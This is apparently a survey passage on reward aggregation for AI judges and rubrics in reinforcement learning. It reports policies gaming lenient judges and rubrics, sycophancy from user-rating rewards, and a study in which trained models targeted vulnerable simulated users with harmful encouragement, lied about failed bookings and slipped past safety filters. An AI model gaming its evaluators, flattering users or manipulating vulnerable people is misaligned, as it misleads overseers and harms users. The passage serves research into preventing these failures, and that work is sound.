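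*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimates shared influences on judges from the correlations among their scores, without using known answers. It separates links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many judges, such as a liking for long answers. For numerical scores, it normally treats the strongest common factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly. It reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks.

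Optimization could undermine the assumption that quality is the strongest factor. If a policy's responses come to differ more in length than in quality, length may become the strongest, and the method would then weight the judges by how much their scores rise with length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated responses to identify the quality factor when the assumption is in doubt.

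*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from physics in which any two judges can tend to vote alike or differently. If these tendencies are the same whatever the right answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlations. If they depend on the right answer, the best rule also uses how much the judges agree as evidence.

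Balasubramanian and colleagues give an extreme example in which each judge says "yes" half the time, whatever the right answer. When the right answer is yes, most of the judges vote the same way, whether that is yes or no. When it is no, their votes split about evenly. A rule that assumes independence can do no better than always guessing whichever answer is correct more often, however many judges vote, while a rule that uses only how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. They also construct cases where each judge is somewhat better than chance and the rule that assumes independence keeps making errors. With six real judges, their method beat the classical ones on relevance, toxicity and summarization tasks.

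### Six rules on the same five judges

Afrin and Shihab tested whether such rules also help a developer choose among responses. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each math problem, five reward models scored them, and each rule picked one solution. At least one solution was correct on 44 of the 120 test problems.

| Rule | Problems with a correct pick (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
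| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for uncertainty | 13 |
| Weights based on the judges' error covariances | 13 |

No rule was clearly better than the mean. The covariance weights gained one problem over the mean, or 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +4.2. The test is too small to rule out a gain of 4 points, which would be valuable because the mean picked a correct solution only 10% of the time. The test also covers only one kind of task and a model that solved 3% of the problems.

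Having several judges did help. Compared with the average single judge, the mean of all five picked a correct solution 2.8 points more often (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated the quality of its picks less. But it still missed a correct solution on 32 of the 44 problems that had one. In an earlier test, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families had only about 1.5 effective votes.

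They also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the panel's error from 80 pairs of checked solutions, but the limit was no tighter than what the range of the scores already implied. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Accuracy before and after optimization

Kohli and Zhao et al. both measure static accuracy, or how often a panel is right about a fixed set of items. A panel's static accuracy can be high even if many of the responses it approves are bad. Suppose only 1% of a policy's responses are good, and a judge passes all of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. The judge is right 99% of the time, but about half of the responses it passes are bad.

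If a second judge with the same error rate must also approve, and the two err independently, only 1% of the approved responses are bad. But if half of the bad responses that fool one judge also fool the other, a third of the approved responses are bad. Reinforcement learning then makes the approved responses more common, including the bad ones.

*Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference and found that the AI reviewers agreed with one another excessively. A single rewrite by a language model could also exploit these reviewers and significantly raise the scores they gave a paper, even though it applies much weaker pressure than thousands of training steps.

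Shared errors limit every aggregation rule, because a rule uses only the judges' scores. Making the judges less alike can therefore help more than adding judges or changing the rule. If Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.20 instead of 0.39, they would be worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

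## Does changing only the aggregation rule change what a policy learns?

Changing only the aggregation rule can change what a policy learns, at least when the policy learns from a rubric. In the most direct test, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a model on medical questions several times with the same prompts and criteria, but changed how the criteria combined into a reward. Under a weighted sum, the model covered more of the rubric but gave much less appropriate answers. Grouping the same criteria so that a response had to meet several at once reversed about a third of that decline. Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics probably explain much of the rest.

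### Two rewards from the same criteria

The medical rubrics typically list 20 to 30 criteria for each prompt. When all the weights are positive, the weighted-sum reward is the total weight of the criteria a response meets divided by the total weight of the rubric. A policy may get no more reward for sending a patient to hospital than for reminding them to drink water, and the reminder is much easier to learn.

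The alternative reward, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns its combined weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. If pᵢ is the probability of meeting criterion i, and the criteria are independent, the expected reward rises with pᵢ at the rate

(Wₖ / W) × (the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

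where Wₖ is the group's weight and W is the weight of the whole rubric. This is the marginal reward under unanimity, applied within each group.

For example, suppose five equally weighted criteria form a group with 25% of the total weight. Under a weighted sum, each is worth 5% of the reward. Under the grouped rule, one criterion is worth 16% if the policy meets each of the other four 90% of the time, but only 1.6% if it meets each of them half the time. The policy therefore gains much more from learning the last criterion in a group it has nearly mastered than from learning an easy criterion in a group it usually fails.

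A high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric combined 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the likely tests and communicating clearly. The emergency group has 59 of the 233 points, so a response that fails it completely can still earn about 75% of the reward.

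ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends by stating what makes a response fail. For instance, a response fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent, however good the rest of its advice is.

### What the medical model learned

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 300 steps of GRPO, using three random seeds for each reward. They measured coverage, the score on criteria written for each test prompt and similar to those used in training. They also measured appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear or buried in other text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, scored both.

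| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
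| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

The weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28.1. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the lost points. Having the judge read the whole list and give a single score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7, about as much as ProRubric. The appropriateness of an 8-billion-parameter model similarly fell from 62.5 to 29.5 with the weighted sum, but only to 45.8 with ProRubric.

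Verbosity alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Training on the weighted sum increased the average response from 3,000 to 11,700 characters, but a tighter length limit that cut the average to 6,800 barely changed appropriateness. A penalty for moving away from the starting model raised appropriateness to 49.3, but only when the penalty was strong enough to keep coverage at 28.4, little better than before training.

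Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving none to formatting or duplicates didn't help either. *Multi-Reward Hacking* suggests a reason: GRPO's rescaling can cancel the effect of a small weight, as in the earlier example of an exploit that fools one judge in five. A critical criterion's weight affects training only once some response in the group meets that criterion.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how each reward would change. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points, the grouped reward by 0.8 and the ProRubric reward by 2.2. Grouping therefore seems to help mainly by reducing the reward for padding. It still penalizes omissions only lightly because, under the formula above, deleting advice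 from a group that already fails for another reason does not lower the reward.

### Where the result is weaker

Training with ProRubric still left the model's appropriateness far below where it started. In a repeat of the runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps under the weighted sum. Under ProRubric, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps but fell to 35.3 by the end of training. The ProRubric model's responses still averaged 9,800 characters, because adding material can help a response pass another group.

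The researchers describe the remaining loss as a trade-off with coverage, but one of their own baselines casts doubt on this. Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses scored 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric, though it lowered accuracy on a medical exam benchmark by 5.7 points.

Partial credit within groups of criteria worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a holistic score, so the results don't show that strictness itself helps. None of these rewards is a sum of separate scores for individual criteria. Putting all the criteria in one all-or-nothing group also preserved appropriateness, but in about two thirds of the groups of sampled responses, every response then got the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups. This may be why coverage was lower.

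The effect also varied by domain. The table shows changes from the untrained model on a separate measure of appropriateness used in all four domains.

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically produced at most 3.2 points of ProRubric's 7.5-point improvement, so most of the improvement also depended on rewriting the criteria. Writing scores improved even under the weighted sum, and the researchers don't have a firm explanation for this.

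The grouped conditions change the judge's task as well as the aggregation rule. The judge reads all the criteria in a group and returns one verdict, instead of returning separate verdicts for a program to multiply together. A judge that reads a group as a whole may detect padding or confusion that it misses when checking a list. To isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, researchers would have to calculate both rewards from the same individual verdicts.

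### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report a similar reversal but attribute it to the judge and the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts with a weighted-sum reward, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with a stronger panel on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

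The panel, which took no part in training, consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had started to credit. They calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that were wrong. This estimate is conservative because they counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

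| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This share would also rise if real improvements ran out while mistakes continued at the same rate, so a rise doesn't prove that the policy was making more errors. But on HealthBench, an outside test, the medical policy did get worse under the weak judge. Its score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, it kept almost all of its gain.

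Using a strong judge solved only part of the problem. When panel members compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

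Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because rubrics mostly list things to include. In their rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to criteria that reward accuracy or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and absence criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

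### How much does each explanation account for?

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they varied different things. Mahmoud and colleagues compared training judges under a weighted sum, so their results don't show whether another rule would have reduced the damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared aggregation rules using a single training judge, which leaves open whether a better judge would have made the weighted sum safe.

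Other experiments suggest that a faulty evaluator or a faulty aggregation rule can cause harm by itself. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training raised the share of answers a verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied rewards that were each meaningful. When these were combined with fixed weights, the total reward on math problems rose while accuracy fell, because the policy had maximized its rewards for format and length.

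The data in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also support part of what Mahmoud and colleagues propose. A judge from the same family as the training judge scored the physicians' criteria. Before training, 27.5% of all the criteria checked were ones that this judge accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro considered unmet. After training on the weighted sum, the figure was about 45%. According to the related judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points instead of 28.1. The policy therefore seems to have learned to give answers that its training judge would score leniently.

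An additional experiment bears on incomplete rubrics. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose under all three rules:

| Rule | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Grouping the original criteria had raised appropriateness to 34.9, and adding a criterion to the weighted sum helped almost as much. The comparison somewhat favors the added criterion, because that criterion and the physicians' test measure nearly the same thing. Still, it shows that a better rubric can help without a new aggregation rule. The two remedies also worked well together, recovering a little over 60% of the loss.

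Weak judges may also undermine grouping. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. The most common cause, at 33%, was a judge accepting a response that met only part of a criterion with two requirements. A group of criteria that gets one verdict is in effect a long criterion with many requirements, so a weak judge could make this mistake more often. Judging each criterion separately and multiplying the verdicts would avoid that particular problem.

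### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on steps that omit that criterion.

Dropping half of the criteria at random doesn't change, on average, which ones are worth satisfying. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, it halves every criterion's expected contribution. But it makes an advantage less reliable when it comes from fewer criteria. Suppose two responses are each 10 points better than their group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth a point each. With half of the criteria dropped, both keep an average lead of 5 points, but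 the standard deviation is 5 points for the first and 1.6 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts, though they present this only as an intuition.

GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a stronger judge for testing. Every 20 steps, both judges scored responses to prompts outside the training set. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores for steps 400 to 600.

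| Model size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains may be noise. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 50%-dropout run of the 4-billion-parameter medical model, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training without dropout. They ran nearly all the other settings only once. The 7-point gain for the largest science model is more convincing, although no repeat run has confirmed it.

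Random omission works less well when several criteria in a rubric contain the same requirement. If three criteria do, independently dropping each with probability 50% removes the requirement only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes it half the time. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, is relative to the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs.

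A method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled responses differ scored 27.0 on medicine, compared with 28.2 for the unmodified weighted sum. The difference is small for single runs, but it is consistent with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where reweighting also failed to help.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have given a much better model than continuing with dropout, but a developer needs to know when to stop. The stronger judge could show this, but it costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

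Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable those responses are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In each of their four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

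### Making one criterion depend on another

A developer can also specify which criteria depend on others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draw a graph for each rubric before training. A link might make credit for using evidence depend on getting the facts right, or apply a penalty for a missing medical disclaimer only if the response gives medical advice.

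Their rule reduces a criterion's credit when its prerequisite probably fails. If the judge gives a criterion a score of p and its only prerequisite a score of q, the credit is p × (q + (1 − q)λ), where λ is the share of credit that survives a failed prerequisite. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that determine whether a criterion applies at all.

Suppose a response scores 0.9 for using evidence but 0.1 for accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite for the evidence score. A weighted sum counts the full 0.9 for evidence, while a strict gate counts none of it because the prerequisite failed. The graph rule counts 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25.

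Unlike the ProRubric experiments, this comparison applies different formulas to individual scores the judge has already given. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs.

| Rule | Medical benchmark | Average of medicine, writing and law |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 66.4 |
| Strict gates | 54.6 | 64.0 |
| Graph rule | 62.9 | 72.6 |

A graph with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8 on the medical benchmark, so the content of the links matters. Writing the same prerequisites into the criteria while keeping the weighted sum raised the average across two policy models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the graph rule. More than half of the graph rule's gain therefore came from stating the prerequisites in the criteria, without changing the aggregation rule.

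These benchmarks score responses against rubrics, so they measure something closer to coverage than to appropriateness, and a policy could score higher while getting worse in ways the rubrics don't cover. In a blind comparison by Lv and colleagues, people preferred the graph rule's responses to the weighted sum's in 73% of cases without a tie. But they judged how well responses seemed to fit the rubric and didn't check medical or legal facts as experts would.

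### When do strict rules help?

Strict gates did worse than a weighted sum in the experiments by Lv and colleagues, but all-or-nothing groups did better than one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. One reason for the difference may be that the strict gates were extremely severe. Even when a criterion and its prerequisite both passed, the gates kept only 19% of the criterion's credit, presumably because other prerequisites had failed, while the graph rule kept 27%.

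Judge errors also accumulate under a strict rule. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all eight criteria in a group gets credit only 43% of the time. Under a weighted sum, it would get about 90% of the credit on average. Giving one verdict for the whole group avoids this accumulation but risks accepting a response that meets only some of the criteria.

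Strict rules look better when partial success has little value. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a model to follow instructions and compared three rewards. Rewarding only responses that met every criterion gave a score of 58.1, rewarding the fraction of criteria met gave 53.6, and averaging the two rewards gave 55.7. The all-or-nothing reward had an advantage here because the benchmark also requires responses to meet every criterion.

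Fan and colleagues try to limit the influence of any one criterion without requiring a response to meet all of them. When some criteria add more to the reward than others, a judge can rank a worse response higher because it meets the criteria that produce the largest score differences. In one dataset, Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when these differences favored the better response, but 86.4% when they favored the worse one. Fan and colleagues clip very high and very low scores before adding them, using limits estimated from the current group of responses. This method gave the best writing score of those they compared, but a policy can still make up for a failed criterion by meeting others.

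### Criteria are not separate judges

These experiments combine scores on different criteria, and a single judge model usually gives all the scores. In the studies of ProRubric, weak verifiers and random omission, the judge returns all its verdicts in one answer. A confident tone that makes this judge lenient can therefore affect its verdicts on many criteria at once. Separate judges also share errors, as in Kohli's panel, but a judge from another developer will sometimes reject what the first one accepts.

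A failed criterion also differs from a dissenting judge, because the judge may be wrong. Requiring every criterion to pass enforces the developer's standards, but requiring every judge to approve also lets any one judge reject an output by mistake.

Finally, rubric criteria change from prompt to prompt, while a panel usually stays the same. A policy trained on rubrics can learn that certain kinds of criteria are easy, such as those that reward naming a relevant fact. A policy trained against a fixed panel could learn the habits of particular judges over thousands of prompts. Targeting could therefore be easier to learn with a panel than with rubrics, but we can't determine that from these experiments.

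## Do policies single out exploitable people among human evaluators?

In simulations, language models have learned to recognize users who reward harmful answers and to give such answers mainly to them. Two deployed models from April 2025 seem instead to have won approval by appealing to tastes that many people share: an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released, and a model that Meta tuned for a public leaderboard.

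### Training on ratings from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first clear demonstration of this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and trained it to get good ratings from the people it talked to. Other language models played those people in four kinds of conversation:

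| Conversation | What the user rewards | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | to encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip or event | a booking that seems to succeed, although the booking tool has failed out of the user's sight | to lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | a good experience after trying it | to leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
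| Politics | agreement | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The simulated users rated responses from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the policy with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses single responses labeled good or bad, and repeated the cycle with new conversations. When every user rewarded harmful behavior, the policy learned it within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wondered about selling medication from work. The trained policy praised the plan and explained how to avoid getting caught. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

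Many real people would rate honest advice from a therapist above encouragement of their harmful habits, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in the therapy conversations. Most users rewarded good advice, while a vulnerable minority rewarded encouragement. The policy saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still giving the others appropriate advice.

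The clue doesn't have to describe a weakness. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favorite color, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned to target the red group faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may make a model more careful at first. In another version, the opening messages were identical and the policy could learn about a user only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

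### Why an average rewards targeting

A panel of judges usually scores the same response, but each of these users rates a different one. The policy can therefore please a vulnerable user without displeasing anyone else. Suppose vulnerable users rate good advice 4 and harmful encouragement 8, while everyone else rates them 8 and 2. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the policy's options look like this:

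| Who gets harmful encouragement | Average rating | Are most users satisfied (6 or more)? | Would most users approve every response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.92 | yes | yes |
| Everybody | 2.12 | no | no |
| Only vulnerable users | 8.00 | yes | no |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.08 points, but no loss elsewhere offsets the gain. The training method may also magnify the gain, because only 6.25% of conversations count as thumbs-up. If the vulnerable 2% of users give the highest ratings, they can supply almost a third of the positive examples.

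Under a majority rule, the reward could depend on whether most users are satisfied with their own conversations. Once the policy has a majority without the vulnerable 2%, it gains nothing by exploiting them, but it also has no reason to treat them well. If 49% of the others are satisfied, the vulnerable users decide whether there is a majority. Alternatively, all users could vote on each response, and the other 98% would reject the harmful ones. This would protect vulnerable users, but only if strangers read private conversations and notice what is wrong. They wouldn't catch the booking lie if they saw only what the user saw. Williams and colleagues didn't compare aggregation rules, so these predictions are untested.

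When ratings are averaged, targeting also requires a reliable clue about who is vulnerable. With the ratings above, a harmful response gains 4 points from a vulnerable user and loses 6 from anyone else, so it raises the average rating only if the user is more than 60% likely to be vulnerable. If half of all users are vulnerable, a clue needs to be 1.5 times as common among them as among the others, but if only 2% are, it needs to be about 74 times as common. An explicit profile can be that informative, but the conversations with identical openings probably were not, since the policy flagged vulnerable users less than four times as often as the others.

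### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up to 75% of the total, but it improved the policy's scores on safety benchmarks.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tested a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. As with panels of AI evaluators, the policy shifted to harmful behavior that the filter accepted. In the therapy and politics conversations, it learned this behavior from borderline cases that passed the filter. In the booking conversations, it stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking. The filter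 missed this even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal targeting. The policy trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When Williams and colleagues had one of the targeting policies write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Splitting satisfaction ratings by type of user wouldn't help either, because the manipulated users are satisfied.

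The study's main weakness is that its vulnerable users are simulated and designed to reward harm. It shows that training can teach a model to find such people, but not how many exist or how reliably a model could recognize them. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct, which is evidence of deception but not of targeting. Paid annotators should be harder to target than users, since a policy normally has no information about who will rate its response.

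### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

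A weighted sum can produce this effect without any change to the primary signal. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The candid answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but the flattering one scores higher overall once user ratings have more than a third of the weight. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights, so we can't tell how large the shift was.

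Users' ratings tend to favor agreeable answers, and the combined reward let those ratings offset the primary signal, so both the users' shared taste and the aggregation rule contributed to the sycophancy. There is little sign that the model singled out vulnerable people. OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Training made the model flattering, and OpenAI then decided to release it. Automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user signals. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data that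 had encouraged the flattery.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good. This gives the testers something closer to a veto. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, also acknowledges that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, a limit that no weighting removes.

### A leaderboard entry tuned for voters

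Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a public leaderboard that began in 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A model that leads another by 100 points has about a 64% chance of beating it.

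In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to optimize for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version ranked second, but the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, and The Decoder (2025) reported that they showed consistently longer and more heavily formatted answers. The unmodified Maverick later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

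heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had labeled the entry experimental. According to The Decoder, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

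The voters' shared taste explains this case better than the aggregation rule does. Voters preferred the livelier answers, so most ways of counting their votes would have favored the customized model. Meta optimized the model by customizing it, and people at Meta decided to advertise the result. It is less clear whether Meta also picked this version because it had scored best in private tests.

### Choosing among private variants

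Such tests were common. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, published a policy that let companies test unreleased models anonymously, get the results privately and withdraw the models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but couldn't see the variants' scores. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

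Testing many variants and publishing the one with the highest score is best-of-n sampling with whole models instead of responses. A variant's score depends on the quality of its answers, how much voters like its style, and luck in the votes, so picking the highest score favors all three.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of luck on scores by entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap is unsurprising because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With margins that wide, the highest score among 27 identical copies would, on average, be about 21 points above the model's true score.

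The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle it, because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. Arena estimated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it falls to zero as new votes come in.

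Collecting new votes corrects for luck but not for an advantage in style. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap here too, but any real difference would persist however many people voted. Arena considers it legitimate to choose the version that scores best, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That defense works if the goal is to measure voters' preferences, but if the goal is to measure accuracy or usefulness, selection can raise the score without improving the model.

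Willison objected that keeping the other variants' scores private rewards companies for gaming the system and hides how well their models usually do. Private testing also gives companies more prompts and votes to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena pointed out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

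### Adjusting for what voters like

The leaderboard had begun to separate style from content before the Llama 4 episode. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which accounts for answer length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items. In simplified form, it fits the votes to

log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

where γ measures how much voters reward style. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and A's extra formatting is worth 0.5. The difference between the adjusted scores is then −0.09, so B would win 52% of the time if both used the same formatting. When the leaderboard applied style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, as Arena reports.

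A later Arena analysis also accounted for emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the experimental Maverick dropped in rank after the adjustment. The analysis is observational, so if cheerful answers also tend to be better, the adjustment removes some credit they deserve. It also covers only the features someone thought to measure, and a company could look for others that voters like.

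The rules on private testing have changed less. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants and get the results privately. A company that wants a score listed before a model's public release must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the models differ. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two other safeguards from September 2025: the site marks scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and it discards votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026, Arena also began correcting votes from a new type of comparison for a bias towards the answer on the left.

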